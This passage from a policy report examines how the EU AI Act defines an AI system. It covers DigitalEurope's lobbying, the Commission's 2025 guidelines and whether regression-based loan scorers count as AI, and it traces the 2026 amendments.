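One could reasonably treat the two versions differently, because the officer can at least explain why they chose each number. But the officer may be as biased as the past decisions used to fit the weights.

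The **trained ranker** is an AI system under every version, and recruitment remains a high-risk use.

The narrowing matters most for rule-based programs with high-risk uses, such as the checklist for job applicants. Its supplier would have had the full set of high-risk duties under the 2021 proposal, but probably has none under the final Act. Without those duties, applicants lose the safeguards that the Act would have added. Parliament's warning about simpler techniques was about this kind of gap.

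A heart monitor that sounds an alarm when the average pulse passes a limit chosen by its engineers probably falls outside the final definition, so its manufacturer can concentrate on the medical device rules. Devices like this were the strongest argument for a narrower definition in 2021, and Recital 12 largely resolves the problem. But a monitor that learned its limit from patient data would still be an AI system, and many of the newer devices made by DigitalEurope's members use machine learning.

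### How much influence did DigitalEurope have?

The final text matches DigitalEurope's October 2023 advice quite closely. It combines Parliament's OECD-style wording with the Council's requirement of inference and its exclusion of human-written rules. But a trilogue reconciles the positions of Parliament and the Council, so some mixture was likely whatever DigitalEurope wrote. The negotiators could then use the OECD's revision as a ready-made text.

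The important changes can also be traced to sources other than DigitalEurope. Denmark proposed an exclusion for codified rules in 2021, the Council adopted a version of it in 2022, and the same idea survived in Recital 12. DigitalEurope had called the definition "too wide" three months before Denmark's comments appeared, but its paper did not suggest that exclusion or a test based on autonomy. Parliament had aligned its text with the OECD before DigitalEurope asked for this in the trilogue. DigitalEurope can claim to have supported OECD alignment as early as 2020, but others supported it too, and the Commission had already borrowed from the OECD in its 2021 proposal.

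DigitalEurope may have had more influence in private than through its published papers. It had three member associations in Denmark and one in Czechia, which led the Council's work when it narrowed the definition. Any of these associations could have spoken to their governments. The public documents contain no emails, meeting notes or drafts showing that they changed the text, but they don't rule it out either. Industry pressure as a whole probably made it easier for governments to narrow the definition, but DigitalEurope's share can't be separated from that of AmCham EU, BusinessEurope and other lobby groups.

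DigitalEurope's other requests in the same paper suggest that its influence had limits. It asked for at least 48 months before companies had to comply, but lawmakers set a general period of 24 months, with 36 for AI in products covered by existing safety laws. It did better on the definition, where many governments already agreed with it.

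## The Commission's guidelines and DigitalEurope's position since 2025

In February 2025 the European Commission published guidelines on which software meets the definition in Article 3(1). The Commission excluded many simple programs, including some that DigitalEurope had called "basic" in 2021, but left it unclear whether logistic regression, the loan scorer's method, meets the definition. DigitalEurope does not appear to have commented on the guidelines. In its papers of 2025 and 2026, it asks for many changes to the AI Act but none to the definition.

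### The consultation of late 2024

The AI Act required the Commission to write these guidelines, and the Commission asked for views between 13 November and 11 December 2024. Most of the consultation's 88 questions were about the banned practices. The Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank, analysed the roughly 380 replies for the Commission in *Analysis of EU AI Office stakeholder consultations* (2025). Industry organisations and the providers and professional users of AI systems sent 47.2% of the replies, and ordinary citizens sent under 6%. CEPS warned that this skew might leave out the interests of the people AI affects most.

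Respondents scored each part of the definition from 1 to 10 for how much it needed explaining. Inference got the top score from 142 respondents and adaptiveness from 111, while 125 gave "machine-based system" the lowest. The Association for Financial Markets in Europe (AFME), which represents banks and other financial firms, gave inference a 10 and asked in its reply, *AI Act consultation definition of AI system and prohibited practices*, how the Commission would distinguish inference from "basic data processing".

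Many respondents wanted the Commission to exclude handwritten rules and simple statistical models, and often named linear and logistic regression. They argued that these methods are deterministic and stop learning once in use. This argument is weak because a neural network with fixed weights can be just as deterministic, and the Act does not require adaptiveness. Other respondents worried that developers could avoid the law by describing AI systems as traditional software.

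### Publication and adoption

The European Commission published a draft of its *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) on 6 February 2025, four days after the definition and the Act's bans began to apply. It formally adopted the guidelines on 29 July as C(2025) 5053. The Commission seems to have made no substantive changes between the two versions, which have the same 64 paragraphs and share misspellings such as "anomality detection".

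The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the definition means. In *The Commission publishes guidelines on AI system definition* (2025), the Commission said it would update them as practical experience and new questions required. It does not appear to have issued a revised version since July 2025.

### How the Commission reads inference

The Commission separates the phase in which developers build a system from the phase in which people use it. In ordinary technical language, a model "infers" when someone gives it an input and it returns an output. The Commission reads Article 3(1) more broadly, taking "infers how to generate outputs" to refer to the building phase, when a system acquires its way of producing outputs through machine learning or a logic- and knowledge-based approach.

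The trained ranker therefore counts as an AI system even though it never changes after training. It inferred how to rank applicants when the training process set its numbers. The loan scorer meets the same test because its weights also came from data.

The reading fits expert systems less well, because they do their reasoning only when somebody uses them. The Commission still counts them as AI and gives early medical diagnosis programs as an example.

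The autonomy requirement still excludes very few systems, because the Commission treats a system as autonomous even if a person has to type in every input, as long as the system then produces the output by itself.

### The four excluded groups

The Commission then describes four groups of software that may fall outside the definition because they can analyse patterns and adjust their output only to a limited extent.

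**Aids to mathematical optimisation** speed up or approximate an established calculation. One example is a weather model that uses machine learning to estimate how clouds behave, which speeds up the physical simulation. Another is a satellite network that predicts traffic to allocate power and bandwidth. Both systems use machine learning, so the Commission's exclusion depends on what the learning does in the system.

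**Basic data processing** follows fixed instructions that people wrote, without learning, reasoning or modelling at any stage. The Commission's examples include database filters, ordinary spreadsheets and sales dashboards that show figures without recommending anything.

**Classical heuristics** are rules of thumb for finding a good enough answer when an exact one would take too long. The Commission's example is a chess program that uses minimax, a method of looking several moves ahead on the assumption that each player will choose their best move. The program scores the resulting positions with a formula and needs no training data.

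That is broadly how Deep Blue worked, and the OECD gives Deep Blue as an example of AI. The EU and the OECD define AI in almost the same words but seem to disagree about whether Deep Blue qualifies, which is discouraging for companies that wanted alignment. The Commission also lists "search and optimisation methods" among the techniques that do enable inference, and minimax is a search method.

Simple prediction systems perform no better than a basic statistical rule. Most of the examples use averages, such as predicting tomorrow's temperature from last week's mean.

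The results for the three test programs, and for the two simpler hiring programs, are as follows:

| Program | Most relevant passage | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Expense rules | basic data processing | not AI |
| Checklist | basic data processing, unless a regulator sees an expert system | probably not AI |
| Running average | simple prediction | not AI |
| Loan scorer | aids to optimisation, which mention logistic regression | disputed |
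| Trained ranker | machine learning, including deep learning | AI |

Read literally, the exclusion of simple prediction covers all systems "whose performance can be achieved via a basic statistical learning rule", even if they use machine learning. If the trained ranker's neural network turned out to rank applicants no better than a simple formula, the supplier could argue that the ranker isn't an AI system, although it would be just as opaque and people's jobs would still depend on it. The Commission probably did not intend to exclude neural networks for performing poorly, but a test based on performance makes that argument possible.

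### Is the loan scorer an AI system?

The dispute comes from one sentence in the Commission's guidelines, which excludes systems that improve mathematical optimisation, or that speed up or approximate established optimisation methods, "such as linear or logistic regression methods". A lender could read this as excluding regression itself, but it could also exclude only tools that speed up regression.

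Strictly speaking, logistic regression is a statistical model, and optimisation is how a lender fits it. For each past loan, let y be 1 if the borrower defaulted and 0 if they repaid, and let p be the probability of default that the formula gives. The lender's software looks for the weights that make this total as small as possible:

total error = sum over all loans of −[y × ln(p) + (1 − y) × ln(1 − p)]

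If a borrower defaulted and the formula had given them a 60% chance of default, that loan adds about 0.51 to the total. If the formula had said 23%, the loan adds about 1.47, so the software moves the weights away from that answer. A tool that found the best weights faster would be an aid to optimisation, but the finished loan scorer only estimates whether a particular person will repay.

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a human rights organisation, defended the narrower reading of the exclusion in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025), published the day after the guidelines. It argued that regression is excluded only when used to improve optimisation and remains covered when it helps to make decisions about people. It relied on a passage where the Commission contrasts better computational performance with adjustments to a system's decision-making model.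 The passage gives the ICCL only limited support because it is about systems that adjust themselves, which a scoring system with fixed weights does not do.

Other parts of the guidelines provide stronger support. The Commission's main example of machine learning is a spam filter that learned from emails marked "spam" or "not spam". The loan scorer learned in the same way from loans marked as repaid or defaulted, and a developer could also build the spam filter with logistic regression. The Commission also lists fraud detection trained on labelled transactions as an example of AI, which is very close to credit scoring.

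The lender can still argue that regression models are excluded. In the next sentence, the Commission says that "those models" can infer but do not go beyond basic data processing, which seems to describe regression models themselves. Many respondents had also asked for that exclusion, so the Commission may have meant to grant it.

Data Protection Report, a law-firm blog, said the exclusion could be "hugely impactful" because lenders and insurers commonly use regression to score credit and underwrite policies. That is also a good reason to doubt the wide reading, since lawmakers put credit scoring on the high-risk list and a court would probably hesitate to accept an interpretation that exempts one of the most common methods. The exclusion of simple prediction doesn't help the lender much either. If 80 of its last 1,000 borrowers defaulted, a system based on the average would give every applicant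 an 8% chance of default. The lender wants the loan scorer because it distinguishes between applicants, giving one a 23% chance and another 60%.

The loan scorer is therefore probably an AI system, but the guidelines have made this less certain than under the Act alone. A lender that relied on the exclusion would risk fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover for breaking the high-risk rules.

### Objections to the exclusions, and the case for them

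The ICCL's most convincing objection is that the Commission contradicts Recital 12, under which any system that can infer goes beyond basic data processing. The Commission accepts that the optimisation models it excludes from the definition can infer, yet says that they do not go beyond basic data processing.

The ICCL also called the Commission's reasoning "bizarre". The Commission suggests that a system may be basic data processing if people have used it "in consolidated manner for many years". But whether a method learns from data does not depend on how long people have used it. The Commission also applies the idea inconsistently, since the early expert systems it counts as AI are decades old.

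The lawyers at Data Protection Report found no obvious logic in the guidelines' examples. As they understood the guidelines, the definition covers complex rules but not basic ones, even when people wrote all the rules, and the Commission never says where basic rules end. They advised companies to check how a tool is used before arguing about whether it infers. If a practice might be banned, they recommended documenting why the ban doesn't apply instead of relying on the claim that the tool is not AI.

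The best argument for the exclusions is that the line has to be drawn somewhere. Under Recital 12, regulators are meant to separate AI from simpler traditional software, and "learns from data" is not enough to do this because even calculating an average is a simple form of learning. Suppose an employer received 80, 100 and 120 job applications over three months and wants the single number that fits them best. If it measures the error by adding up the squared differences, the best fit is the mean, 100, which gives a total of 800, compared with 1,100 for 90. The mean is therefore a regression with no inputs. To exclude a running average but include a neural network, a regulator needs some threshold of complexity, as CEPS had recommended, and any threshold will look arbitrary to people whose systems fall near it.

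Data Protection Report suggested that the Act may be aimed at new technologies whose risks people do not yet understand well, which would also be a reason to treat old methods differently. Lenders have long experience with regression, and its transparency fits DigitalEurope's 2021 argument about simple methods.

But a familiar method can still be unfair, as when a formula includes an applicant's postcode. And if regression is exempt from the high-risk duties while neural networks are not, lenders have a legal reason to choose regression even when it predicts less accurately. DigitalEurope warned against this kind of incentive in 2020. Some people would welcome it in lending, because lenders can at least explain a regression's result to a rejected applicant. It would probably have been better to keep regression in the definition and reduce the duties for models that are easy to explain, but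 the Commission could not do that through guidelines on Article 3(1).

### DigitalEurope's papers of 2025 and 2026

DigitalEurope does not appear to have published a reply to the consultation or a reaction to either version of the guidelines, so there is no public record of whether it thinks the exclusions are right, too narrow or too vague. It may have replied privately. Microsoft, which was a DigitalEurope member in 2020, took part in the consultation.

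DigitalEurope set out its main demands in *Digital simplification package* (2025), published on 4 June, four months after the draft guidelines. It wanted high-risk duties to start only 12 months after the relevant technical standards were ready. It also asked lawmakers to abolish the registration of AI systems, stop authorities from demanding source code and make the Commission's AI Office independent. It proposed no change to Article 3(1).

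DigitalEurope did not mention the definition guidelines in the paper, although they were already available and it discussed the Commission's forthcoming guidelines on general-purpose AI models. It also paid close attention to wording elsewhere in the paper, where it worried that "sole purpose" might limit the exemption for scientific research to non-commercial work.

On 16 February 2026, DigitalEurope repeated most of these demands in *AI omnibus* (2026), its response to a Commission proposal to amend the Act. Its main request was that lawmakers pass the delay of the high-risk rules as a separate law, to leave time to debate the other changes properly. It again made no request about the definition of an AI system. Digital Watch's *DIGITALEUROPE urges changes to EU AI Act rules for industry* reports that the association wanted more discussion of how to define high-risk AI systems, but this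 is the separate question of which AI systems carry heavy duties.

DigitalEurope doesn't say in its papers whether it was satisfied with the definition, thought that reopening it would be hopeless or risky, or had more urgent problems.

Another business group, the Federation of German Industries (BDI), was still asking for clarity about adaptiveness in 2026. A clearer definition of the term would make the text easier to read but would not change the result for any of the test programs, because adaptiveness is optional.

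### The two meanings of Annex I

In 2026 DigitalEurope campaigned for an "Annex I merger". The campaign concerned only Annex I of the final Act, which covers product law. In the 2021 proposal, Annex I was the list of AI techniques, the subject of DigitalEurope's first complaint about the Act.

The AI Act's annex of product laws has two sections. A high-risk AI system in a product under Section A, such as a medical device, must meet the Act's requirements alongside the existing product rules. For products under Section B, such as cars and aircraft, the requirements apply later, once the Commission writes them into the product rules. DigitalEurope wanted to move everything in Section A to Section B.

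DigitalEurope answered its critics on 9 April 2026 in *Q&A* (2026). TÜV AI.Lab, from the testing industry, had found that 11 of the 12 product laws in Section A contained no requirements specific to AI, and argued that moving them to Section B would in practice exempt their products. DigitalEurope replied that the finding described the laws before the change, and that manufacturers would face the same high-risk duties by a different route. It also pointed out that only about 20 of the 44 bodies that certify medical devices planned to seek approval under the AI Act. The certification problem is real, but critics had good reason to worry about a gap in protection, since protection under Section B depends on the Commission updating each law in time.

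The merger would have helped the makers of heart monitors that use machine learning. The final definition still covers those monitors, and Section B would have combined the makers' two sets of duties. The merger would not have changed which software counts as AI.

### The AI omnibus

The amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), is dated 8 July 2026. It entered into force on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows that lawmakers did not change the wording of Article 3(1).

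They did change the definition of a "safety component" because they decided the old one risked covering too much. This change matters to manufacturers. A component now has a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. Software that only adds convenience or improves performance does not qualify. It can still be an AI system, but it avoids the heaviest duties.

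Lawmakers moved machinery to Section B but left medical devices in Section A, although the Commission had proposed in December 2025 to move them too. They also softened the duty to train staff, so it now matters even less whether a program with a harmless use counts as AI. Companies must take measures to support their staff's knowledge of AI but no longer have to ensure a sufficient level of it.

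The high-risk duties for the loan scorer and the trained ranker now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Products under Section A have until 2 August 2028. In May 2026 the Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The law firm CMS notes in *EU Commission opens public discusson on draft guidelines* that a system must still qualify as an AI system before it can be high-risk.

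A lender that already uses a credit-scoring model may not need to decide soon whether it is an AI system. The Act largely exempts high-risk systems that were on the market or in use before its duties begin, unless their design changes significantly, though the exemption is narrower for public authorities. But a lender that introduces a new regression model in 2028 will have to decide whether the model is an AI system, and it can't rely on the Commission's sentence about logistic regression for the answer. The exemption also weakens the Commission's case for treating long use as a sign that software isn't AI, because the Act already protects most old systems without reclassifying them.
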